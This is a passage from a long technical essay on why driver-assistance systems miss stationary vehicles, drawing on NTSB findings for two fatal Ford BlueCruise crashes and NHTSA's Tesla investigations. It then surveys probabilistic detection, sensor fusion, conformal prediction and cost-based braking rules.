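In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, the Ford was doing about 75 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia on 3 March, another Ford was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 when it hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a disabled Toyota Prius, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. Neither Ford braked or steered away before the crash.

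#### The Philadelphia log

Ford's BlueCruise module records the last two seconds before a crash. Five times a second, it stores the position of the vehicle ahead, estimated from the camera and radar together, whether that vehicle is moving, and a confidence level from 0 to 5. The second column gives distances to the Elantra, estimated from the Ford's speed.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Logged vehicle ahead | Confidence |
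|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 64 m | Moving, 71 m ahead, 4.7 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.8 | 57 m | Moving, 71 m ahead, 5.1 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 51 to 19 m | None | 0 |
| 0.4 | 13 m | Stationary, 15 m ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 | 6 m | Stationary, 8 m ahead | 0 |

The NTSB concluded that the moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis, whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. For about a second after the Genesis moved out of the way, the log has no record of a vehicle ahead, although the Elantra was less than 51 metres away. A camera image from one second before impact shows a car in the lane.

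In the raw data, the module enters "moving" by default when it has no vehicle to report, so "moving" in those rows does not mean that the software mistook the Elantra for a moving car. The log shows a missed detection followed by a very late correct one.

The camera system did not detect a threat during those two seconds. NTSB inferred that the detection at 0.4 seconds came from the radar, and that a radar signal alone may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking. The lack of a confident detection was logged, but the investigators inferred each sensor's part in the error.

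Emergency braking required a confidence level of 5, a strict threshold, but lowering it would not have helped because the confidence never rose above 0. The detection also came too late. If the car needed 0.2 seconds to apply its brakes and then decelerated at 1 g, it could have avoided the Elantra by starting to brake at 2.0 seconds. Starting at 1.6 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to about 25 mph. Starting at 0.4 seconds, the car would still have hit the Elantra at more than 65 mph.

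#### Stationary vehicles above 65 mph

The module in the San Antonio car recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. Two other modules recorded that automatic emergency braking was switched on and that the car never requested it. These records show that the system did not respond, but not whether either sensor registered the Honda.

In the San Antonio crash, the Honda was probably not hidden behind another car until the last moment. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver ahead had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, but the NTSB concluded from her account that the Ford was not directly behind her.

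Even perfect detection would not have made the cruise control slow down, because Ford designed it to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph and both cars were going faster than that. Ford told NTSB that the system could otherwise mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for stationary vehicles and brake without cause. This design closely resembles the radar filter that Musk described after Williston, but it is better documented because federal investigators published its speed threshold and the reason for it.

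Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving, so the cruise control can still respond to a car that brakes to a halt ahead. Because the filter depends on an object's tracked motion, the system can ignore a stopped vehicle even if it has correctly labeled it a car.

Ignoring stationary vehicles above 65 mph makes sense as a way of reducing phantom braking. If the cruise control brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop from 45 mph but 187 metres from 75 mph. At the higher speed, it has to identify an object from much farther away, where a car and a bridge are harder to tell apart. But a driver who relies on the system has no obvious way to know about the 65 mph limit. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not mention the limit.

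The remaining system was emergency braking, which, according to the manual, could detect stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed, although darkness could reduce its performance. Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like those of the two crashes.

The NTSB attributed both crashes primarily to the Ford drivers. One had been looking at his navigation screen, and the other was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. For the San Antonio crash, it also listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. It had not treated the equivalent failure in the Williston crash as a cause.

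### Braking for hazards that are not there

Ford's filter addresses the opposite error, unexpected braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into this problem in about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Drivers reported that their cars had braked suddenly on highways while driver assistance was on.

This comes to about one complaint for every 1,200 cars, but it doesn't measure the share of cars affected, because many drivers never complain to a regulator and others may complain after reading about the problem in the news. A complaint is also only weak evidence of misidentification, because the driver knows that the car slowed and that the road looked clear, but not what the software detected. The software might have labeled a shadow as a vehicle, but it might also have slowed the car for reasons other than misidentifying an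 object, such as predicting that a truck in the next lane would move over or reading the wrong speed limit from a map.

TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two crashes in October 2025 in which a Tesla stopped on a freeway and another vehicle hit it. In Mesa, Arizona, a pickup hit the stopped Tesla. In Florida, a Model 3 was hit after it stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4. The stops are unexplained, so little can be concluded from them. The news site Electrek matched both crashes to redacted reports suggesting that a Level 2 system had been on within 30 seconds of the impact.

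The cars might have stopped for a hazard that was not there, or because of a fault, an action by the driver, or a driver who did not respond to alerts. Ford's and Tesla's systems are designed to slow or stop the car if the driver ignores repeated warnings. Without a log of why the cars stopped, these crashes cannot count as documented phantom braking.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The largest current US investigation of this kind is into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that uses cameras but no radar. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

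In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that often precedes a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect that the cameras' view had deteriorated, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

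These are missed detections. NHTSA based its findings on Tesla's data, but the public has only the agency's summary. The evidence is therefore stronger than a manufacturer's unsupported account but weaker than a published log.

#### Why a blinded camera is a different fault

A detector that labels an elephant as a cow has a usable image and draws the wrong conclusion from it. In dense fog, the image may contain almost no trace of the car ahead. More training images, a longer list of labels or a better classifier can help with the elephant, but they cannot recover information that never reached the camera. (They can still help in light fog or weak glare, when some of the car's outline remains.)

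The danger is that the software treats an empty-looking image as an empty road. Suppose that the chance of a stopped vehicle within the next 100 metres is one in 1,000, and that the detector finds 99% of such vehicles in clear air but only 20% in fog. If the detector reports nothing, the chance that a vehicle is there anyway is:

clear air: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or about 1 in 100,000

fog: 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.0008, or about 1 in 1,250

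(Dividing by the total chance of no detection barely changes these values.) The detector's output is the same in both cases, but the risk is 80 times higher in fog. To account for this, the software needs a separate estimate of how well the camera can see.

Tesla's degradation detection is supposed to monitor the camera's view and warn the driver when visibility is poor. But a warning just before impact does not give the driver time to take over. A system could also respond by slowing the car until it can stop within the visible distance, which doesn't require identifying any object in the fog. With 50 metres of visibility and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car could travel at no more than 39 mph, even with no delay before braking.

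Tesla updated its degradation detection after the fatal crash. Jalopnik reported that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA found that failures had occurred both before and after software updates, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

Jalopnik argued that radar, which Tesla stopped using in 2021, might have helped because fog and glare have little effect on it. Musk said at the time that vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than useful information. Radar would probably help less with a stopped vehicle than with a moving one, because it has long had difficulty distinguishing stopped vehicles from signs and bridges.

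More recent crashes add little evidence about causes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November on federal filings that listed one of Tesla's systems as engaged. The filings establish a possible connection to the automation, but they don't show that the software misidentified anything.

### What the US braking rule tests

The Mach-E had performed well in the standard tests of automatic emergency braking, but the two fatal crashes happened at more than 70 mph, faster than the tests with a stopped vehicle ahead. The US government's rating program and IIHS ran these tests at no more than 25 mph, and Euro NCAP, the European rating program, at no more than about 50 mph. IIHS raised its maximum to 43 mph in 2025.

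The new federal standard is more demanding. NHTSA's 2024 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, requires compliance from 1 September 2029, unless the proposed delay goes ahead. Small-volume manufacturers get an extra year.

According to the NTSB, the standard requires a car to avoid hitting a moving or stationary vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, emergency braking only has to activate, and the standard does not specify how much it must reduce the impact speed. Cars must also avoid pedestrians at up to about 45 mph.

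In the 2023 proposal that NHTSA summarized in the final rule, the 62 mph figure applied to tests in which the driver also brakes. The proposed maximum for tests without driver braking was 50 mph, which is the more relevant figure here because neither Ford driver braked.

NTSB estimated how the standard might have changed the San Antonio crash. A car that can just stop from 62 mph has to start braking about 146 feet (45 metres) before the obstacle. If the Ford had braked equally hard from the same distance, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. In one study of rear-end crashes, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at the higher speed and below 1% at the lower one. However, the standard would not require a car to start braking that early at 74 mph, so the benefit is uncertain.

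None of the tests includes the side of a crossing truck, a crash barrier, or an overturned truck. In the vehicle tests, the test car approaches the rear of a dummy car that is stopped, moving more slowly, or braking. The rule specifies the dummy's side view, but no test has a car approach that side. A manufacturer could therefore pass every test with a system that would still let a car drive under a trailer like the ones at Williston and Delray Beach.

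The tests address the failure in the Ford crashes, at least up to 62 mph. A system that ignored all stationary vehicles would fail them. Rear-end crashes are common, with nearly 2.2 million reported to US police in 2019, so it makes sense for a first standard to start with them. But passing shows that a car can detect the rear of a car-shaped object, and gives little evidence of how it handles other objects.

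### Why nobody can calculate a rate

The rate of misidentification can't be calculated from public data, which include neither a count of the errors nor a measure of how much driving the systems did.

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required manufacturers to report crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The crash must also have involved a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a vehicle that had to be towed. The order doesn't require a report if a car mislabels an object and the driver brakes in time, or if the car brakes for a shadow and no one hits the car.

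Manufacturers can also report only the crashes they learn about. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35, but these counts do not show how likely each system was to crash. For 83% of Tesla's reports, the source was data transmitted by the cars. Ford's data programs did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Tesla's reporting is also incomplete. The company told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented a uniform analysis of crashes, and the agency believed this could have led to under-reporting.

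Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's public page for the Full Self-Driving investigation were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. A company may have legitimate trade secrets in a crash report, but without a description of what the software detected, outsiders cannot distinguish a misidentified object from a late prediction or a driver's mistake.

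The order does not require manufacturers to report how far their cars drive with the system on. Suppose that ten published crashes clearly involved a misidentified object, that these are between 20% and 100% of all such crashes, and that the cars drove between one and five billion miles with the system on. The true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 50 crashes per billion miles. With a range that wide, no one could tell whether one system was safer than another or whether a software update had helped.

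The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes and to record more data, including whether each system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and whether it had a fault. The recommended data does not explicitly include the detector's labels or confidence scores, which investigators would need to determine whether the system missed an object, misclassified it or dismissed it.

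## Probabilities and broader categories in place of a single label

A car's decision to brake should depend on the probability that something solid is in its path and how serious each possible mistake would be, rather than on the most likely label for the object ahead. Braking can be justified even when the top label is "sign", if the chance that the object is a truck is high enough.

### The expected-cost rule

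Let p be the probability that an obstacle blocks the lane, C_collision the cost of hitting it, and C_false the cost of braking for nothing. If the car keeps going, its expected cost is p × C_collision. If it brakes in time, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Braking is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_collision)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the system should brake when the probability of a collision exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Suppose the software gives an object a 90% chance of being a sign and a 10% chance of being a truck. Counting a needless stop as a loss of 1, continuing has an expected loss of 100 and braking has one of 0.9. A system that minimizes expected loss therefore brakes, even though it would drive on if it acted only on the top label.

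The penalty for a needless stop depends on the traffic. With a lorry close behind, it might be 20 instead of 1, which raises the threshold for braking to about 0.02. The threshold also rises if the car is too close to stop in time, because braking then only makes the collision less severe.

At a probability of exactly 0.001, the car stops needlessly 999 times for every real obstacle. The chosen costs imply that this is worthwhile, but a driver who sits through hundreds of needless stops may switch the system off. The formula accounts for that risk only if engineers include it in C_false.

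### Combining weak evidence

Suppose a car's radar picks up a large stationary echo ahead, and the odds that such an echo comes from a crossing truck are 1 to 100,000. Each sensor's reading then changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a sensor's reading is if a truck is there than if there isn't one. In this example, the ratio is 50 for the camera and 20 for the radar.

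| Evidence used | Odds of a truck | Probability | Above 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 1 to 100,000 | 0.00001 | No |
| Camera only | 1 to 2,000 | 0.0005 | No |
| Radar only | 1 to 5,000 | 0.0002 | No |
| Both | 1 to 100 | 0.0099 | Yes |

Neither sensor passes the threshold on its own, so the car doesn't brake under a rule that requires both to pass or a rule that requires only one. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1,000, which raises the probability to about 0.01, high enough for the car to brake.

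Tesla's agreement rule could not add up the evidence from the camera and radar, but doing so might not have been enough at Williston either. If the camera there could not distinguish the trailer from the sky at all, its likelihood ratio was 1, and a radar ratio of 20 would still have left the car below the threshold.

A detector's score reflects both the image and how common each object was in the training images, so it is not a likelihood ratio. For example, if trucks appeared in training at odds of 1 to 100 and the detector gives a new object odds of 1 to 2 of being a truck (a score of 0.33), the image has raised the odds by a factor of 50. Engineers should multiply the odds of encountering a truck on the road by 50. If they put 0.33 into the cost rule instead, the car will brake as if trucks blocked the road as often as they appeared in the training images.

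### Errors that sensors share

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent. When no truck is there, a false reading from the camera must not make one from the radar more likely. But a large white metal panel above the road could cause false readings from both.

The table shows how much this matters for a hypothetical million echoes, ten of them from trucks. The camera gives a truck-like reading for 50% of trucks and 1% of harmless objects, and the radar does so for 80% and 4%, which produces the ratios of 50 and 20. In the last column, half of the camera's false readings come from overhead panels that always give a truck-like radar reading too.

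| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks that both sensors pick up | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless objects that mislead both | 400 | about 5,200 |
| Combined likelihood ratio | 1,000 | 77 |
| Probability of a truck | 0.0099 | 0.0008 |
| Brake at a threshold of 0.001? | Yes | No |

If the errors are independent, the car makes 400 needless stops to avoid four collisions, which is worthwhile if a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. If the errors are shared, it would make about 5,200 needless stops, which together would be worse than the four collisions. Software built on the false assumption of independence would brake anyway, making 13 times as many needless stops as its designers expected.

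A detector's errors in the label and the box can also be correlated. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* that distance, poor image quality and objects in the way tend to make both less reliable.

Ten successive camera frames of the same white panel against the same sky contain little more information than one. For readings with normally distributed errors and a correlation of r between each pair, n frames carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent frames. If each frame favours a truck by 2 to 1, ten independent frames would favour it by 1,024 to 1. With r at 0.9, ten frames are equivalent to only 1.1 independent frames, and the combined ratio is about 2.1 to 1. The same applies to evidence against a truck, so ten reports of an empty road within a second are much weaker evidence than ten independent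 reports.

### The rule on driving images

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) apply the same expected-cost rule to boxes from YOLOv8x, a public detector. They keep a box if its probability of containing a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss, equal to C_collision divided by C_false. A separate model estimates the probability from 68 features of the box, such as its score, its size and the gap between its top two labels.

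On test images from BDD100K, the driving dataset used to fit the model, the estimated probabilities were off by 0.11 percentage points on average. They were less accurate on a separate set of foggy images. Of the boxes the model gave about a 9% probability, 17% contained real objects, so it underestimated the chance of an object when visibility was poor.

Taylor and colleagues also measured the false alarms that result from limiting misses. They set a separate threshold for each type of weather and time of day, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects. These thresholds produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in fog, rain, sand and snow, and 43 to 117 at night on BDD100K. A false alarm need not cause a phantom stop, since a car can ignore boxes outside its path, but a low threshold leaves many false boxes for tracking and sensor fusion to filter out.

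The detector kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001, but 11% to 18% of objects never got a matching box, so no threshold could recover them. Part of the evaluation was only planned, including a guarantee on misses for the new rule.

Probabilities near 0.001 are also hard to check. Among 10,000 boxes with that probability, about ten should contain real objects, but the count could easily be seven or thirteen by chance. Estimating the true rate to within about 10% takes around 100,000 labeled boxes at that probability, and more if engineers check fog, night and rain separately. The largest λ in the planned tests is 100, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.01.

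### Training on human disagreement

One way to get more useful probabilities is to change the labels used in training. Normally, a training image of a truck has a value of 1 for "truck" and 0 for everything else, even if it is so blurred that people disagree about it. A soft label records the share of people who chose each category. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy:

loss = −sum of (human share × log of network's probability) over all labels

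Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probability for each label matches the share of people who chose it. If 60% of people chose "truck" and 40% chose "automobile", a network that gives "truck" 0.99 and "automobile" 0.01 has a loss of 1.85, while one that gives them 0.60 and 0.40 has a loss of 0.67.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image, on 10,000 tiny images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories. They trained eight kinds of network on the soft labels and compared them with the same networks trained on ordinary labels.

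On other CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a harder set with less typical examples, such as zebras labeled as horses, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The probabilities improved more than the accuracy, with cross-entropy on the harder set falling from 2.9 to 1.8. Networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. That helps the cost rule, because a wrong top label leaves more probability for the right one.

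Peterson and colleagues also claim that soft labels make networks more robust to deliberate attacks, but the evidence is mixed. Under a simple attack, soft labels improved accuracy for five of the eight networks. Under a stronger attack that altered the image step by step, accuracy fell to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with soft labels, although the attack needed more steps to do the same damage to networks trained with soft labels.

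None of these tests involved driving. The participants had to choose from the same ten labels as the network, so their disagreement can't show that an object belongs to none of them. Human disagreement also reflects what people find ambiguous in a picture. A person may easily tell apart a trailer and an overhead sign that produce similar radar signals, so soft labels for camera images would not capture the ambiguity in the radar data.

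### Retreating to a broader category

A classifier that gives similar probabilities to "truck" and "bus" could report "vehicle" instead. *Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for choosing how specific a label to report. The method arranges the labels in a hierarchy and adds up the probabilities of the specific labels to get the probability of each broader category. It then balances the chance that an answer is correct against how informative it is.

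A hypothetical classifier assigns probabilities of 0.35 to truck, 0.30 to car, 0.15 to bus and 0.20 to sign. The first three are vehicles and all four are objects, so the category "vehicle" has a probability of 0.80 and "object" has a probability of 1. The information in an answer is log₂ of the total number of labels minus log₂ of the number of labels still possible given that answer. The method adds a bonus for being correct to this information, then multiplies the sum by the probability of the category.

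| Answer | Probability | Information | Value, bonus 0 | Value, bonus 1 | Value, bonus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.35 | 2.00 bits | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| Vehicle | 0.80 | 0.42 bits | 0.33 | 1.13 | 2.73 |
| Object | 1.00 | 0 bits | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

As the bonus grows, the best answer changes from "truck" to "vehicle" and then to "object". Deng and colleagues increase the bonus until the answers reach a chosen accuracy on a separate set of images.

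On a collection with 1,000 specific labels, an ordinary classifier was right 41.5% of the time. With the accuracy requirement set at 90%, the new method gave a specific label for 28% of images, an intermediate category for 55%, and the uninformative top category for 17%. In a smaller test, the researchers removed five classes from training, including ambulances and race cars. The ordinary classifier could never label these correctly. The new method often gave a correct broader category, but its accuracy guarantee did not cover these classes.

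*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) developed the idea further by giving engineers more control over the trade-off between error and specificity. It describes the earlier method as the only previous attempt to control this trade-off. But the broader category can also be wrong. In tests on skin-lesion images, *H$^2$EDL* (2026) traced 70% to 74% of the errors in specific labels to one early choice among four broad groups. Supplying the correct group raised accuracy from about 57% to 79%.

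For driving, the hierarchy should reflect what the car has to do. A truck and a bus both require braking, so "vehicle" is specific enough. A truck and an overhead sign require opposite responses, but the only category that includes both is something like "large metal object". Using that category expresses the uncertainty correctly but doesn't determine whether the car should brake.

A broader category helps only if later steps handle it cautiously. Uber's software in Tempe had a broad category, "other", but predicted that anything in it would stand still. A category such as "road user", with a path predicted from the pedestrian's observed movement, would have been much more useful.

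### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one. Engineers calibrate it on labeled objects that the detector did not train on. For each object, they subtract the detector's probability for the true label from 1. With 99 objects and a target of including the true label 90% of the time, they take the 90th smallest result. If that result is 0.85, the set for any new object includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

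For the dumpster with values of 0.49 for background, 0.40 for vehicle and 0.11 for pedestrian, the set contains background and vehicle. The planner therefore still receives vehicle as a possible label.

*Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) states that the prediction set contains the correct label with at least the chosen probability, whichever classifier produces the scores. This guarantee requires the calibration objects and the new ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means that both come from the same mix of conditions. Calibrating on objects seen on clear days therefore gives no guarantee for objects seen in fog.

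Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all objects. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) warns that the sets can leave out rare labels almost entirely. If one object in 10,000 is a crossing trailer, sets that always leave out "trailer" lower the average coverage by only 0.01 percentage points. Engineers can instead require the target for each label separately, but they need enough examples of each. A useful guarantee of 99% takes at least 99 calibration examples of crossing trailers, and one of 99.9% takes 999. As a compromise, the paper proposes averaging coverage over labels, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

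An object outside the closed set has no correct label to include, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it at all.

Ries and colleagues tested conformal methods on three driving datasets, KITTI, BDD100K and CODA. They tested label sets only on KITTI, because the detector's less certain labels on the other two would have made the sets too large to be useful. The KITTI sets contained an average of 1.77 labels and included the correct one 99.85% of the time, against a target of 99%. But the detector's labels on KITTI were already more than 99% accurate, so this was an easy test with little ambiguity.

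Ries and colleagues also enlarged the boxes to allow for errors in position. With settings that guaranteed at least 60% coverage, the enlarged boxes contained the whole object 69% to 75% of the time. The method corrected fewer badly placed boxes on CODA, the collection of unusual road scenes, than on the other collections. The CODA test used only the eight categories that the two collections share. Ries and colleagues also split each collection at random into calibration and test objects, but a car that encounters a new kind of object has no calibration sample of that kind.

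Most of these guarantees also cover only objects that the detector has found. AR-CP, a 2024 system that Taylor and colleagues describe, combines label sets with broader categories for objects in driving video. It replaces a large set with the category its labels share, which reduces the average set from 6.16 labels to 1.00 at 90% coverage. Engineers can extend a guarantee to missed objects by applying it to the confidence threshold, as Taylor and colleagues did in their weather tests, but this causes more false alarms.

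### Evidential uncertainty

A classifier can give a label 0.5 because the evidence is balanced or because it has hardly any evidence. Evidential deep learning tries to distinguish the two. The network gives each label a weight, and the label's probability is its weight divided by the total. Its uncertainty from lack of evidence, called epistemic uncertainty, is

uncertainty = number of labels / total weight

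The dumpster's values of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11 could come from weights of 49, 40 and 11, which total 100 and give an uncertainty of 0.03. They could also come from weights of 1.47, 1.20 and 0.33, which total 3 and give an uncertainty of 1. The probabilities are the same, but the higher uncertainty in the second case is a good reason for the car to be more cautious. The total weight keeps the kind of information about overall level that softmax discards.

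Critics doubt that the total measures a lack of evidence, and *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) raises the same question. A training image has a label but no correct amount of evidence. To keep the network from assigning too much evidence, engineers add a penalty that pulls the weights down, and they choose its strength. A stronger penalty gives higher uncertainty for the same image. The value may therefore be useful for ranking objects from familiar to strange, but it is not a probability that engineers can put straight into the cost rule.

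Evidential outputs can also be badly calibrated. In the comparison in *H$^2$EDL*, the evidential method I-EDL tied for second in accuracy on one of the two collections, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 45.6 percentage points.

In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested evidential uncertainty on unfamiliar objects in a driving simulator. They put animals absent from the perception model's training data on the road, and the model alone detected none of them. They then combined the model with a second program that looked for an obstacle when uncertainty was high. The combined system detected the animal in 29% of the frames containing one in one simulated town and 33% in another, with no false alarms. Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the remaining misses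 to the uncertainty estimates, which did not always trigger the second program. The recordings contained few frames with animals, so the percentages are imprecise.

### Scoring detectors on their probabilities

Standard tests give engineers little reason to improve a detector's second-choice labels. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall et al., 2018) proposed a score that gives them a reason to, called probability-based detection quality (PDQ). It is meant to complement average precision.

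PDQ pairs each real object with at most one detection. The label quality of a pair is the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. The spatial quality measures how well the detector's uncertain box fits the object's pixels. *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019) sets out how they combine:

quality of a pair = √(label quality × spatial quality)

PDQ = average quality of the pairs × pairs / (pairs + false detections + misses)

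If a detector assigns a real vehicle a 0.40 probability of being a "vehicle" and its spatial quality is 0.90, that pair of detection and object scores 0.60, even if the detector's top label was wrong. With eight such pairs, two missed objects and two false detections, the detector's PDQ (Probability-based Detection Quality) is 0.60 × 8/12, or 0.40. According to *The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge* (2019), the score is highest when the detector's uncertainty is correctly calibrated, so exaggerating confidence or doubt should not raise it.

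But a good PDQ score does not show that a detector is safe for braking. PDQ gives a miss and a false detection the same weight, whereas the cost rule might weight them 1,000 to 1. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that PDQ also uses a single confidence threshold and works only for two-dimensional boxes. This second limit matters because a car needs an object's position in three dimensions.

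### Correcting labels from context

Kimbrell and colleagues mainly keep single labels instead, and correct them by reasoning about what other cars are doing. If several cars are crossing an intersection from the side, the light facing the test car is probably red, whatever label the detector gives it. If several cars change lanes at the same place and no intersection explains it, something is probably blocking the road. They write such rules as a logic program, with exceptions, and use the program's conclusion when it differs from the detector's.

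They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows three of the eight traffic-light tests, including the largest and smallest gains in accuracy.

| Simulated traffic | Accuracy, detector alone | Accuracy with rules | Red lights found, detector alone | Red lights found with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 cars | 48% | 85% | 14% | 99% |
| Town 3, 200 cars | 26% | 81% | 10% | 84% |
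| Town 4, 100 cars | 35% | 41% | 8% | 21% |

The detector was unusually poor in these tests, which left a lot of room for improvement. Guessing red or not red at random would be right about half the time. In another experiment, the detector was 61% to 79% accurate alone and 83% to 96% accurate when high uncertainty triggered the rules. This is better evidence that the method can help a reasonable detector.

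For stopped vehicles, the detector alone found the obstruction in 23% to 93% of frames, depending on the recording, and adding the rules raised this to 100% in all four recordings. But every frame contained an obstruction, and every recording included a group of cars changing lanes around it, so the test did not measure how often the rules would report a nonexistent obstacle when several drivers changed lanes for another reason. Kimbrell and colleagues conclude that their work proves 100% accuracy is possible, but a simulation of selected situations can't establish that.

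The approach also needs other traffic. It would have had little evidence to use at Williston, where no cars are known to have swerved around the truck ahead of the Tesla. It suits the Philadelphia Ford crash better, because the Hyundai Genesis had just swerved around the stopped cars. Even there, the published rule might not have applied, since it requires at least two vehicles to behave the same way.

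Reasoning about context is compatible with using probabilities. A system could treat a swerve by the car ahead as evidence with its own likelihood ratio, instead of letting it overrule the detector. This evidence might be especially valuable because the other driver sees with their own eyes from a different position, and is less likely to share the errors of the following car's camera and radar.

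### Confident errors and the final decision

The main objection to all these methods is that reporting probabilities does not correct a network that is confidently wrong. If the network gives background a probability of 0.99995, only 0.00005 remains for an obstacle, which is below the threshold of 0.001, so the car drives on as it would with a single label. Recalibration does not fully solve this. Taylor and colleagues describe earlier work in which recalibrating a detector on foggy street images roughly halved its calibration error, but the fog still made its bounding boxes less accurate.

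Engineers can limit the damage by assuming that each sensor's software sometimes fails completely. Suppose that for 1% of obstacles, the camera's output is the same as it would be for an empty road. Then no camera reading can reduce the odds of an obstacle by more than a factor of 100, however high the network's confidence score is.

The limit can change the decision if another sensor has strong evidence. With prior odds of 1 to 100,000, a lidar ratio of a million would raise the odds to 10 to 1. A camera ratio of 1 to 100 million would then reduce them to 1 to 10 million, and the car would not brake. With the limit, the odds would be 1 to 10, and the car would brake. The drawback is that the camera can no longer outweigh a strong lidar echo from something harmless, such as a cloud of steam. The limit also makes no difference if every sensor gives strong evidence for the wrong conclusion.

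The car must eventually brake or not, so a threshold has to discard the uncertainty at some point. But a detector that drops a box with a score of 0.49 discards it too early, before radar, tracking or the severity of a collision can affect the decision. The car also has options between braking hard and not braking, such as slowing gently while it gathers more evidence. The following example measures harm in units of one needless hard stop.

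| Action | Cost if the road is clear | Cost if an obstacle is there | Best when the probability of an obstacle is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 | below 0.00003 |
| Slow gently | 0.02 | 400 | 0.00003 to 0.0024 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 0 | above 0.0024 |

In the earlier truck example, the probability from the camera alone (0.0005) or the radar alone (0.0002) is now high enough for the car to slow gently, and the probability from both combined (0.0099) is high enough for it to brake hard. The car would also slow gently in the example with shared errors, where the probability was 0.0008. The threshold for hard braking is higher than before because the car can now reduce the risk by slowing gently, which is less disruptive.

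However, the slowing must be mild enough for drivers to tolerate, because a car that slows when the probability of a truck is 0.0002 will slow about 5,000 times for every real truck.

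## Occupancy maps and learned representations that do not name objects

The methods in the previous section consider more than one label for an object, but nearly all of them still start from a list of labels. A driving system can also describe an object without naming it, using properties that matter for driving, such as position, size and movement. At Williston, the car could have stopped without any label for the trailer if its software had detected something solid filling the space ahead.

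### Distributed representations

The simplest way for a network to represent a set of things is to give each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. They grant that it is easy to understand, because the network's structure mirrors that of the knowledge, but complain that this has led many people to assume it is best. A detector's final scores are a local representation, with one output for "car", one for "pedestrian" and so on.

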